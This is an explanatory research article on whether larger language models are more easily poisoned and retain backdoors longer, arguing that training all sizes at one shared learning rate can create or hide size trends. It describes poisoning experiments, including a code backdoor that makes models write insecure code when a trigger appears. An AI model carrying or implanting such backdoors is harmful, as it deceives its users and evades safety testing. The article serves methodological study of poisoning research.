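# Model size, data poisoning and backdoor persistence when all models are fine-tuned at the same learning rate

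## The two claims about model size, and why the learning rate matters

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two stages. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, which outsiders can tamper with. They or their customers then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does a particular job. Harmful examples can enter the data at either stage, through malice or carelessness.

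A model's size is its number of weights (or parameters), the numbers that training changes. Sizes range from under a billion to more than a trillion. Research on poisoning has produced two claims about size, which people tend to confuse with each other.

The susceptibility claim is that larger models learn harmful behaviour from fewer poisoned examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 models on poisoned data and found that larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour.

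The persistence claim is that backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger brings out, survive safety training for longer in larger models. An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) is usually cited for this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiment as finding that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models.

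One claim can be true without the other, since a model might pick up bad behaviour quickly and lose it just as quickly. Bowen and colleagues warn that if both are true, hidden behaviour would become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow.

Either way, the evidence comes from training models of several sizes and comparing them. Using the same learning rate for every size is convenient, but it can create an apparent size effect where none exists or hide a real one.

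### Poisoning, backdoors and doses

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Research on model size uses the term a bit more loosely. For example, Bowen and colleagues simulate one case in which there is no attacker and a company has simply curated its data badly.

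Some data poisoning changes a model's behaviour on all kinds of input, whereas a backdoor is behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. Because a model that misbehaves on every input would score 100%, Souly and colleagues also report clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should.

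Persistence is how much of a backdoor remains after further training, whether or not that training was meant to remove it. For example, a backdoor has persisted if its attack success rate falls from 95% to 90% over a round of safety training, but mostly hasn't if the rate falls to 5%.

The dose can be stated as a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, or as a poisoning rate, their share of the training data. Fifty poisoned examples among 5,000 make a rate of 1%. Adding 45,000 clean examples lowers the rate to 0.1% but leaves the count at 50. The distinction matters when comparing model sizes because developers usually train larger models on more data. Bowen and colleagues gave every model a dataset of 5,000 examples, so in their work an equal rate is also an equal count. Souly and colleagues pretrained larger models on more text, so the same count is a lower rate in a larger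 model's data. "Fewer poisoned examples" can therefore mean a lower count or a lower rate.

### What the learning rate does

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model processes a small set of examples, the batch, and the training program computes the loss, a number for how far the model's predictions were from the right answers. The program then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight that way. In the simplest method, gradient descent, the rule is

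$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, g(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g$ for the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the number that sets how far each step moves the weights. Take a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2. A learning rate of 0.01 moves it to 0.480, and a rate of 0.001 moves it only to 0.498.

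Language-model training mostly uses Adam or its variant AdamW, refinements of gradient descent that rescale the gradient separately for each weight. As a result, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a fine-tuning service. How far a weight can move during training therefore depends as much on the number of steps as on the learning rate.

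An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The worked example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has 1,000 examples and a batch size of 50, so one epoch takes 20 steps and five would take 100. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001 (papers write 1e-4), Adam could move a weight by about 0.01 in total over those 100 steps, but only if every step moved it in the same direction.

Most training runs use a learning-rate schedule, which multiplies the rate by a factor that changes over the run. In the software from Thinking Machines, a linear schedule starts at the full rate, falls to half of it at the midpoint and ends near zero; a cosine schedule has about the same start, middle and end but follows a curve between them. A linear schedule would cut the possible travel in the example to about 0.005. Two papers can therefore both report a learning rate of 1e-4 even though their models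 were trained by quite different amounts.

If the learning rate is too low, training ends before the model has learned all it could from the data. If it is too high, each step overshoots, and training becomes unstable or diverges. The loss-optimal learning rate lies between these extremes and gives a model the lowest loss on held-out clean data (data kept out of training and free of poison). In classical theory, which *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models, the best rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss, so a more sharply curved loss requires smaller steps. Two models with differently shaped losses will therefore generally have different loss-optimal rates.

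The type of fine-tuning matters here too. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains small added matrices instead. Where the original model has a weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

with $W$ frozen, $\gamma$ a constant, and $B$ and $A$ two thin matrices that hold all the trainable numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16 adjusts about 131,000, or 1 in 128. QLoRA does the same on a compressed copy of the model, to save memory.

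LoRA and full fine-tuning need different learning rates. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, though the company's documentation puts the ratio at 20 to 100. A rate such as 5e-5 can therefore be ordinary for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA.

### How a shared learning rate can mislead

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small model and a large one on the same poisoned data, both at a learning rate of 0.00001. The backdoor then appears on 15% of triggered inputs in the small model and 60% in the large one. The small model's figure is lower because, at that learning rate, it has hardly learned anything from the data, harmful or harmless. This under-training could be mistaken for resistance to poisoning, but it would also leave the model's loss on clean text well above what the same model could reach.

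That is a confound. The difference comes from how well the training setting fits each model, but the researcher attributes it to size. The table shows what the researcher would have seen at other learning rates. All the numbers are invented.

| Learning rate | Small model: clean loss | Small model: attack success | Large model: clean loss | Large model: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 2.60 | 5% | 1.97 | 45% |
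| 0.00001 | 2.40 | 15% | 1.90 | 60% |
| 0.00003 | 2.28 | 40% | 1.96 | 65% |
| 0.0001 | 2.20 | 60% | 2.10 | 75% |
| 0.0003 | 2.35 | 70% | 2.60 | 80% |

The small model's loss-optimal rate is 0.0001 and the large model's is 0.00001. When each model is trained at its own rate, both reach 60%, and the 45-point gap disappears. The large model does worse in every row. Repeating the comparison at several shared rates would not have exposed the problem, because each row still gives both models the same rate.

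Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* distinguishes the scientific setting, whose effect the experimenter wants to measure, from nuisance settings, which the experimenter has to tune separately for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. In its worked example, which is very close to the present case, the experimenter tests whether a network with more layers does better by tuning the learning rate separately for each number of layers. The experimenter can also keep a setting fixed, but then the conclusion may hold only for that setting's chosen value.

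Research on LoRA shows that a shared learning rate can create an apparent advantage in this kind of training. Researchers have published many variants of LoRA, with large reported gains over the original. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 such papers and found that 46 presented results under a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for nine variants and for plain LoRA, all ten peaked within one or two percentage points of each other. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people often make the same mistake with plain LoRA, reusing their full fine-tuning rate and concluding that LoRA works poorly. None of this is evidence about poisoning.

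A shared learning rate could also bias the results against the susceptibility claim. If the rate suits the small model but under-trains the large one, it would hide a real size effect. There is decent reason to expect some effect to remain when the learning rate is tuned for each model, because larger models tend to learn more from each example.

The effect on persistence is harder to predict because the learning rate can be wrong both when the researcher implants the backdoor and during the safety training that follows. If a shared rate under-trains the small model at both stages, its backdoor starts out weak, so safety training may remove it easily and make the large model's backdoor look durable by comparison. But the safety training also barely changes the small model, which tends to preserve the backdoor. These errors bias the comparison in opposite directions, and only experiments can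 show which is larger.

### Two questions about size

"Are larger models easier to poison?" is really two questions, and much of the confusion comes from answering one and reporting the other.

The fixed-recipe question is how model size affects the result when everyone uses the same settings. A shared learning rate is the correct design for it, and in the invented table the large model is worse at every rate. The question matters in practice because plenty of people who fine-tune models never change the settings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends starting without specifying the number of epochs, the learning-rate multiplier or the batch size, and letting the company choose defaults from the size of the dataset. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, and since May 2026 organisations that had never used it can no longer start training jobs there, but people who fine-tune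 openly available models also copy recipes from one another. For someone who runs a contaminated dataset through a standard recipe, the recipe's effect on their chosen model matters more than the reason for it.

The tuned question is what effect model size has when each model trains at a learning rate suited to it. This matters for forecasts because a developer that spends heavily on a very large model will probably not train it at a rate chosen for a small one, so a trend that exists only at a shared rate is a poor guide to how such a model will behave. Some tools are also starting to set suited rates by default. Thinking Machines offers a function that recommends a learning rate for a given model from its hidden size (the width of its internal representations), though so far only for the Llama and Qwen families. The company says its defaults usually come within 0.5% of the best result,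 but its *Sweep case study* still recommends a sweep, which systematically tests values across a range, to find the best rate for a particular task.

To answer the tuned question, a researcher needs a per-size sweep, which means training each model size at several learning rates and then comparing the sizes by a stated selection rule. The result depends on the rule. Picking the rate with the lowest clean loss represents a developer who wants a good model and doesn't know about the poison. In the invented table, attack success is then 60% for both sizes. Picking the rate with the highest attack success represents the worst case, and gives 70% for the small model and 80% for the large one. But at that rate the large model's clean loss has risen from 1.90 to 2.60, and few people would want to use the model. A more realistic worst case adds a utility limit, which is the largest loss of general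 ability allowed when choosing the settings. If clean loss stands in for general ability and may rise by at most 0.1 above each model's best, attack success is 60% for the small model and 65% for the large one.

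## How the best learning rate changes with model size

In the invented table, the learning rate that minimized loss was ten times as high for the small model as for the large one. A shared learning rate can mislead in this way only if the best rate also differs between real models of different sizes. If it were the same for every size, a shared rate would suit them all about equally well or badly.

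Theory and pretraining experiments both suggest that the best learning rate falls as models grow. The evidence from fine-tuning, which is closer to most poisoning experiments, is mixed. One company's sweeps show the best rate falling steeply with size in the Llama family and hardly at all in the Qwen family. Another company's sweeps show the best rate for LoRA staying flat as models grow in both families.

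### Why a wider model may need smaller steps

Larger models usually have more layers and also wider ones, meaning that each layer passes more numbers on to the next. The theory is mostly about width. In a layer of width $n$, each output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however wide the layer is. One training step therefore changes $y$ by a sum of $n$ small terms, each about $\eta$ times an input. These terms could cancel out, but mostly they don't. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so the signs of the steps follow the signs of the inputs. When a similar input comes along later, nearly all the terms push $y$ the same way, and the total change is about

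$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta \, n \, |x|$$

where $|x|$ is the typical size of an input. With inputs of about 1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, one step changes the output by about 0.02 in a layer of width 2,048 and by about 0.08 in a layer of width 8,192. To change both outputs equally, the wider layer needs a quarter of the learning rate.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a method called the maximal update parametrisation, which makes the Adam learning rate for hidden weights inversely proportional to the width. Plain gradient descent has some protection because the gradients of hidden weights shrink as layers get wider. Adam removes this protection by rescaling the gradients.

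The largest stable learning rate may fall more slowly than one over the width. If the steps were unrelated to the inputs, the terms would partly cancel and their sum would grow only as the square root of $n$. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) worked out both cases in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. The largest stable Adam rate for hidden layers falls as one over the width when steps and inputs line up fully, and as one over the square root of the width when they don't line up at all. For a layer four times as wide, that means dividing the rate by four in the first case and by two in the second. The team also trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 26.8 billion weights, and concluded that earlier theory may have been too conservative about which learning rates would work.

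The effect is clear in networks trained from scratch. In one test in *Tensor Programs V*, researchers tried 64 combinations of settings on a quarter-width copy of a translation model. When they used the best settings on the full-width model without rescaling them, training diverged.

Another of their experiments shows how a shared learning rate can distort a size comparison. At one small learning rate, wider models reached lower training loss, until the pattern broke at a width of 2,048. At one large learning rate, wider models did worse. Testing only one of these rates would have led to the wrong general conclusion about width.

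The best learning rate for a whole model may not fall as fast as one over its width. The argument for that scaling applies to hidden layers. The word embeddings, which turn each word fragment into a list of numbers, change by an amount that doesn't depend on width, so lowering the rate for the entire model leaves them under-trained. The best single rate is a compromise between the best rates for the hidden layers and the embeddings. The theory also assumes that training starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones, and *Tensor Programs V* warns that its method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

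Pretraining experiments agree on the direction but not on the slope. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models from scratch and fitted the loss-optimal rate as

$$\eta^* = 1.79 \, N^{-0.713} D^{0.307}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights outside the embeddings and $D$ is the amount of training text in tokens (word fragments). Ten times as many weights, trained on the same text, lower the optimum by a factor of 5.2. Developers usually give larger models more text, though, and if the text also grows tenfold the factor is only about 2.5. Two earlier laws in the paper's comparison imply factors of 2.3 and 1.7 for ten times the weights on the same text.

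Extrapolating any of these laws to much larger models is risky. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, trained models of 22 million to 707 million weights and found that the curve of the best learning rate bends upward at larger scales. Laws fitted to the smaller runs therefore overestimated how much the best rate falls as models grow, and predicted rates that were too low for the larger runs.

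### Why LoRA may behave differently

LoRA trains two thin matrices, and its output depends on their product, which changes the arithmetic. In the standard set-up, the matrix $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero. After a few steps, the entries of $B$ are about as large as the learning rate $\eta$. The entries of $A$ have also moved by about $\eta$, and because $A$ acts on all $n$ inputs, its result has shifted by about $\eta n$. LoRA then multiplies the two, so its contribution to the layer's output is about

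$$\eta \times \eta n = \eta^2 n$$

provided the scaling constant $\gamma$ is one over the rank, which cancels the effect of rank. Keeping this contribution steady as $n$ grows requires a learning rate proportional to one over the square root of the width. This is the result that Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) derive in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*. For full fine-tuning, under the same assumptions, they get one over the width. A model four times as wide would then need half the learning rate with LoRA but a quarter of it with full fine-tuning.

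How LoRA's best learning rate scales with model size depends heavily on the starting values of its matrices $A$ and $B$. Chen and colleagues find that LoRA follows the same rule as full fine-tuning when $B$ starts random, $A$ starts at zero and $\gamma$ is constant. Lee and colleagues saw a related effect when they fine-tuned a small Qwen model. The best rates for plain LoRA and PiSSA, a variant that differs only in its starting values, differed by about a factor of ten. The best rate may therefore scale differently in two papers that both report using "LoRA".

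The derivation assumes a simplified version of Adam, one trainable layer and a fixed number of steps, and it holds exactly only in the limit of very large width and rank. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly by changing the rank on a given model, so their results support their rules for rank better than their rule for width. Finding out how the optimum moves across a real family of models requires fine-tuning each model in it at many learning rates, which two companies have done.

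### Thinking Machines' formula

Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, part of the documentation for its fine-tuning service, gives this estimate of the loss-optimal rate:

$$\eta^* = 5 \times 10^{-5} \cdot M \cdot \left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{P}$$

$H$ is the model's hidden size. $M$ is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent $P$, which sets how quickly the optimum falls with width, is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. For LoRA the formula gives these rates:

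| Hidden size | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.9e-4 | 5.0e-4 |
| 4,096 | 2.9e-4 | 4.7e-4 |
| 8,192 | 1.7e-4 | 4.5e-4 |

Full fine-tuning rates are a tenth of these. Within one model family, the best learning rates for two models differ by the ratio of their hidden sizes raised to the power $P$. For Llama, going from a hidden size of 2,048 to 8,192, roughly from 1 billion weights to 70 billion, divides the best rate by $4^{0.781}$, or about 2.95. Going from 4,096 to 8,192, or from 8 billion weights to 70 billion, divides it by about 1.7. For Qwen, going from 1,536 to 8,192 divides it by only about 1.14, which is too little to matter in most experiments.

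The exponents come from Thinking Machines' sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu3, a public dataset of instructions and answers. The researchers fitted a separate exponent for each family. They also let LoRA's optimal learning rate depend on width differently from that of full fine-tuning, but the best fit showed no extra dependence on width. In these sweeps, the two optima therefore fall by the same proportion as width grows, whereas the theory from Chen and colleagues predicts that the ratio between them grows. Thinking Machines' own derivation also predicted a growing ratio and didn't match the sweeps, and the company says it has no adequate explanation yet.

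I would not put much weight on the exact exponents.

The Llama exponent is ten times the Qwen exponent, although the two families have similar designs, and Thinking Machines reports the difference without explaining it. The 0.5% accuracy it reports for its recommended rates is also weak evidence for the exponents, because loss usually changes little near the optimum, so a formula with a somewhat wrong exponent could achieve the same accuracy.

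The formula also leaves out the length of the run. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and LoRA's effective learning rate rises as $B$ grows. Short runs therefore need a higher rate. Based on preliminary evidence, Thinking Machines suggests about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of under about 100 steps, and 10 times for longer ones.

### The Baseten sweep

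*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a larger sweep from Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses. The sweep covered nine dense models, which use all their weights on every token: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The researchers trained each model on four datasets from real customer tasks, using 5,000 examples for one epoch.

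The researchers planned 1,008 runs: 720 with LoRA, at five learning rates from 3e-5 to 3e-3, and 288 with full fine-tuning, at four rates from 3e-6 to 1e-4. They kept the 970 runs that ended with a lower held-out loss than the original model.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about 1e-3 at all model sizes in both families, and the best rate for full fine-tuning was near 3e-5. Using 1e-3 for every LoRA run, instead of the best rate for each case, raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats (the usual unit of loss).

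For Qwen, the two companies largely agree that model size hardly affects the best learning rate. The sweep is also decent evidence against the best LoRA learning rate in this family falling in inverse proportion to width. Hidden size in the Qwen3 models ranges from 1,024 to 5,120, so such a fall would be fivefold and should have been visible on a grid whose rates are about three times apart. A fall in inverse proportion to the square root of width would be about 2.2-fold and harder to spot.

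For Llama, the conflict is weaker than it looks. The three Llama models have hidden sizes of only 2,048 to 4,096. Over that range, Thinking Machines' formula predicts that the best learning rate falls by a factor of about 1.7, well under one step of the grid. O'Neill and colleagues interpolated between the rates they tested, but with only three models the estimate is still imprecise. Their 95% interval for the exponent in full fine-tuning of Llama runs from 0 to 0.97, which includes the formula's 0.781. Their Llama models also stop at 8 billion weights, so the sweep did not test the 70-billion size, where the formula gives its lowest rates.

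The companies' absolute figures also differ, and part of the gap for LoRA may come from the learning rate schedule. Thinking Machines held the learning rate constant, while O'Neill and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which averages about half its starting rate. A cosine run starting at 1e-3 therefore lets the weights move about as far in total as a constant run at 5e-4, which is close to what the formula gives for small models. The difference in schedules can't explain the gap for full fine-tuning, which is in the other direction.

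The sweep contains one sign that larger models tolerate high learning rates less well. All the unstable runs were LoRA runs at the top rate, 3e-3, and most were on the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve on its starting point in any of its 16 runs at that rate. O'Neill and colleagues remark that "larger models have lower optima", which seems to conflict with their finding that the best rate shows no trend with size. Both could be true if the highest workable rate falls with size while the loss stays nearly level across the rates below it. The theory of width is mainly about the highest stable rate. It's also possible that the optimum does fall, but by less than this grid could show.

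O'Neill and colleagues also tested three larger Qwen models that use only some of their weights on each token. They ran a full sweep on the 30-billion-parameter model, and 1e-3 was the best LoRA rate in 13 of 16 cases. But this model's hidden size is 2,048, the same as the 1.7-billion dense model's, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of width. They trained the 80-billion and 235-billion models with LoRA at only the default rate, 1e-3, so those runs show that this rate works at that scale, but not that it is the best one.

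The best learning rate can also vary with the dataset. Across the four datasets, the best full fine-tuning rate varied by a factor of about two with the number of tokens per example, and the best LoRA rate by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. So a rate that suits a model on one dataset may be somewhat too high or too low on another, including a poisoned one.

Even a well-chosen shared rate can affect a size trend. O'Neill and colleagues fitted curves for how loss falls with model size, in which a larger exponent means a steeper fall. On one dataset, the exponent was 0.51 when every model was fully fine-tuned at 3e-5 and 0.33 when each model used its own best rate. The exponent changed by 0.06 or less on the other three datasets, and it did not visibly change for LoRA. The exponents are very uncertain because each was fitted to six models, but a shared rate could distort a poisoning trend in the same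 way, even when it raises the loss by as little as the average of 0.005 nats seen here.

The most useful figure for judging poisoning studies would be how much less each model size learns at a rate far below its optimum. O'Neill and colleagues plot loss against learning rate for all nine models in an appendix, but don't give numbers for this difference. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at 1e-4, a tenth of the LoRA optimum, switching from a cosine schedule to a constant rate lowered the loss in all six comparisons, by 0.0175 nats on average. The constant rate moved the weights further and this helped, so the model was under-trained at 1e-4. It remains unclear whether a 0.6-billion-parameter model would be more or less under-trained.

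### Which way a shared rate biases the results

None of these studies used poisoned data, so what follows is an inference from them and not a result that they report. It starts from the ratio between the shared learning rate and each model's own loss-optimal rate:

$$\rho = \frac{\eta_{\text{shared}}}{\eta^*}$$

By Thinking Machines' formula, the shared rate of 5e-5 that Bowen and colleagues used would be 10% of the optimal LoRA learning rate for a Llama model with a hidden size of 2,048, 18% for one with 4,096 and 30% for one with 8,192. For Qwen models, it would rise only from 10% of the optimum at a hidden size of 1,536 to 11% at 8,192. If the Baseten result is right and the optimum is 1e-3 for every model, 5e-5 would be 5% of the optimum for all of them.

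In the Llama case, as in the invented table, the smaller models are more under-trained than the larger ones, which inflates the trend behind the susceptibility claim. The amount of inflation depends on how steeply attack success rises between 10% and 30% of the optimal learning rate. If attack success is already near 100% in every model, or the backdoor hasn't begun to appear in any of them, the threefold difference in $\rho$ may have no visible effect.

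The direction holds only while the shared learning rate is below all the models' optima. When it is above them, the larger model is further from its optimum and more likely to become unstable. It might learn the poison less well, or it might break down in ways that attack success rate doesn't measure. I don't see a general argument for which would happen.

 

As before, the biases at the two stages of training have opposite effects on persistence. If safety training uses a shared learning rate below every model's optimum, the larger Llama model loses its backdoor faster, which could hide a real tendency for backdoors to last longer in larger models. A study that found greater persistence in larger models despite this bias would be stronger evidence for that tendency.

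Implanting the backdoor at the same learning rate in both models may embed it more deeply in the larger one and so make it look more durable there. This difference may not show in the initial attack success rate, since both models can start at 99% even though one has learned the backdoor much more firmly. It appears only when safety training begins to weaken the backdoor.

If the best learning rate changes little with model size, all these biases shrink. A low shared rate would still under-train every model, and so could lower attack success at every size, but it would do much less to create a trend with size. On current evidence, this is the more likely situation for LoRA on Qwen models. The case for a substantial bias is strongest for Llama models that span a wide range of sizes.

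The loss-optimal rate, which the analysis above relies on, may be a poor guide to how well a model learns poison, because loss on held-out clean data doesn't measure that. When a backdoor appears in only 1% of the examples, the model has far fewer chances to learn it than to learn the clean task, so the best rate for learning the backdoor could be well above the loss-optimal one. The invented table showed this pattern, with attack success still rising after clean loss had started to get worse.

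Even without poison, clean loss is an imperfect guide to behaviour. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size for a given model and dataset, lower loss generally went with better scores on the task that the data was meant to teach, but other behaviour followed loss less closely. For example, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for eight epochs, once with a decaying learning rate and once with a constant one. The final losses were almost the same, at 0.14 and 0.13 respectively. But on a test of following explicit instructions, the model trained with the decaying rate scored 39% and the one trained with the constant rate scored 15%.

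How often a model refuses dangerous requests or responds to a trigger could diverge from clean loss in the same way. If the learning rate at which models learn poison best falls more slowly with size than the loss-optimal rate, or doesn't fall at all, then $\rho$ overstates the bias, and if it falls faster, $\rho$ understates it. Testing this requires measuring attack success directly at several learning rates for each model size.

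## Fine-tuning experiments that compare poisoning across model sizes

The main evidence for the claim that model size affects susceptibility to poisoning comes from Bowen and colleagues, who fine-tuned all 24 of their open models at the same learning rate. If that rate suited some model sizes better than others, the mismatch could explain much of the size trend in their Llama models, but probably very little of it in their Qwen models. Smaller studies have produced conflicting results on whether size matters at all.

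### Twenty-four models and one recipe

The models came from eight series, each a set of similar models released in several sizes: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and their developers had already safety-trained all of them. The researchers also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, so those results can't show a size trend.

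Bowen and colleagues built three poisoned datasets:

| Dataset | Harmless examples | Poisoned examples | Test | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | Text from books | Helpful answers to harmful requests | 50 harmful requests | 0 to 1 |
| Sentiment Steering | Text from books | Commentary hostile to one politician | 50 new questions about the politician | −1 to 1 |
| Code Backdoor | Secure code | Insecure code when a trigger is present | 100 new coding tasks, with and without the trigger | −1 to 1 |

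Code Backdoor is the only dataset that implants a backdoor. Each dataset had 5,000 examples and came in five versions, with 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the examples poisoned (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 examples).

GPT-4o graded the answers. The main measure was the learned overall score, which is a model's score after a given epoch minus its score before fine-tuning. For example, a model whose score on the harmful requests rises from 0.05 to 0.45 has a learned overall score of 0.40.

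This subtraction removes differences that existed before training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the poison. The researchers point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. A cleaner measure would subtract the score of the same model after training on the dataset version with 0% poison.

All the open models were fine-tuned with the same settings: AdamW, a learning rate of 5e-5 falling linearly to zero, a batch size of 4, five epochs, and QLoRA with 4-bit compression and a rank of 16. Training took 1,250 steps per epoch, or 6,250 in total. At the highest dose, each model trained on 100 poisoned examples five times each.

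### How large the size effect is

To estimate the trend, the researchers fitted a regression, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \delta_p + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $\alpha_s$ is a separate baseline for each series and $\delta_p$ is one for each poisoning rate. The slope $\beta$ is the effect of size. Because each series has its own baseline, $\beta$ comes from comparing models within a series, such as a small Llama 2 with a large one. It makes no difference whether Llama models are more vulnerable than Qwen models in general.

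| Dataset | $\beta$ after epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | p-value after epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if model size had no effect. At the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, the trend is significant after every epoch for Harmful QA, after the last two epochs for Sentiment Steering, and never for Code Backdoor.

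What a slope of 0.063 means depends on the base of the logarithm, which the researchers don't state. The size axis of their main graph has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion weights. Each is about 2.72 times the one before, which points to the natural logarithm. On that reading, the predicted difference between a model with 1.5 billion weights and one with 72 billion is

$$0.063 \times \ln\left(\frac{72}{1.5}\right) = 0.063 \times 3.87 \approx 0.24$$

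on a scale from 0 to 1. With a base of 10 it would be only 0.11. The standard error of 0.020 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.40 around the 0.24, so the effect could be modest or very large. The same conversion gives 0.15 for Sentiment Steering and 0.09 for Code Backdoor, on scales that are twice as long. Most series also cover a narrower range than 1.5 to 72 billion. For Llama 2, which runs from 7 to 70 billion, the Harmful QA slope predicts a difference of about 0.15.

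These intervals may understate the uncertainty. Models in the same series resemble each other, so their errors aren't independent, and researchers usually correct for this by grouping the errors. Bowen and colleagues describe grouping them by model in the text but by series in the caption of the results table. With only eight series, grouping by series tends to make the intervals too narrow.

The evidence is weakest for backdoors, where Bowen and colleagues call their results inconclusive but suggestive. This is easy to miss in later accounts such as *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), which describes a 72-billion-parameter model as learning hidden backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

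The experiment measured how much models of different sizes learned from the same number of poisoned examples. Working out from this whether larger models need fewer poisoned examples, which the experiment did not directly measure, requires knowing how the score rises with the number of poisoned examples at each size.

*Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with the same coefficients, tested whether the size trend depends on the poisoning rate. After one epoch, the trend was weaker at lower rates for Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering. This pattern later disappeared for Harmful QA and reversed for Sentiment Steering, while Code Backdoor never showed a clear pattern. The lowest non-zero rate was 25 poisoned examples in 5,000, so the trend could still disappear at much lower rates.

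### Gemma 2 runs the other way

In the Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight slopes is probably extreme partly by luck. They therefore used an estimate that pulls each series' slope towards the average of all eight.

After five epochs, the corrected Gemma 2 slope was −0.063 for Harmful QA and −0.141 for Sentiment Steering, with estimated probabilities of 96% and over 99.9% that the true slope is negative. A second correction method also gave 95% intervals entirely below zero for these two datasets. For Code Backdoor, the slope was −0.011 and the probability was only 64%, so Gemma 2 may have no trend on that dataset.

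Without Gemma 2, the upward trend across the other series is significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except for Code Backdoor after the first. Excluding Gemma 2 makes this weaker support for the backdoor result, because dropping the series that fits worst will strengthen almost any trend, and the researchers had no reason to exclude it before they saw its results.

It's unclear why Gemma 2 differs. Its 2-billion-parameter model is more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the difference may come from that model's vulnerability rather than a larger model's robustness. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, could be responsible.

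The learning rate could also explain the Gemma 2 result, but neither Thinking Machines' sweeps nor Baseten's included Gemma models, so they don't show how the best rate changes with size in this series. If a low shared rate were the main reason small models looked resistant, the smallest Gemma 2 model should have looked resistant too. Either the best rate changes differently with size in Gemma 2, or another factor outweighs the effect of the learning rate.

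### Could the learning rate explain the trend?

The shared rate of 5e-5 is 20 times lower than the LoRA rate that O'Neill and colleagues found best for models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. On its face, that suggests Bowen and colleagues under-trained every model badly. I think the real gap is much smaller, because their runs were so long. With 6,250 steps and a linear schedule, the furthest a weight could move is about

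$$6{,}250 \times 0.00005 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.16$$

O'Neill and colleagues trained on the same number of examples, but for one epoch. Their runs with a batch size of 16 had about 313 steps, so at 1e-3 with a cosine schedule the limit is

$$313 \times 0.001 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.16$$

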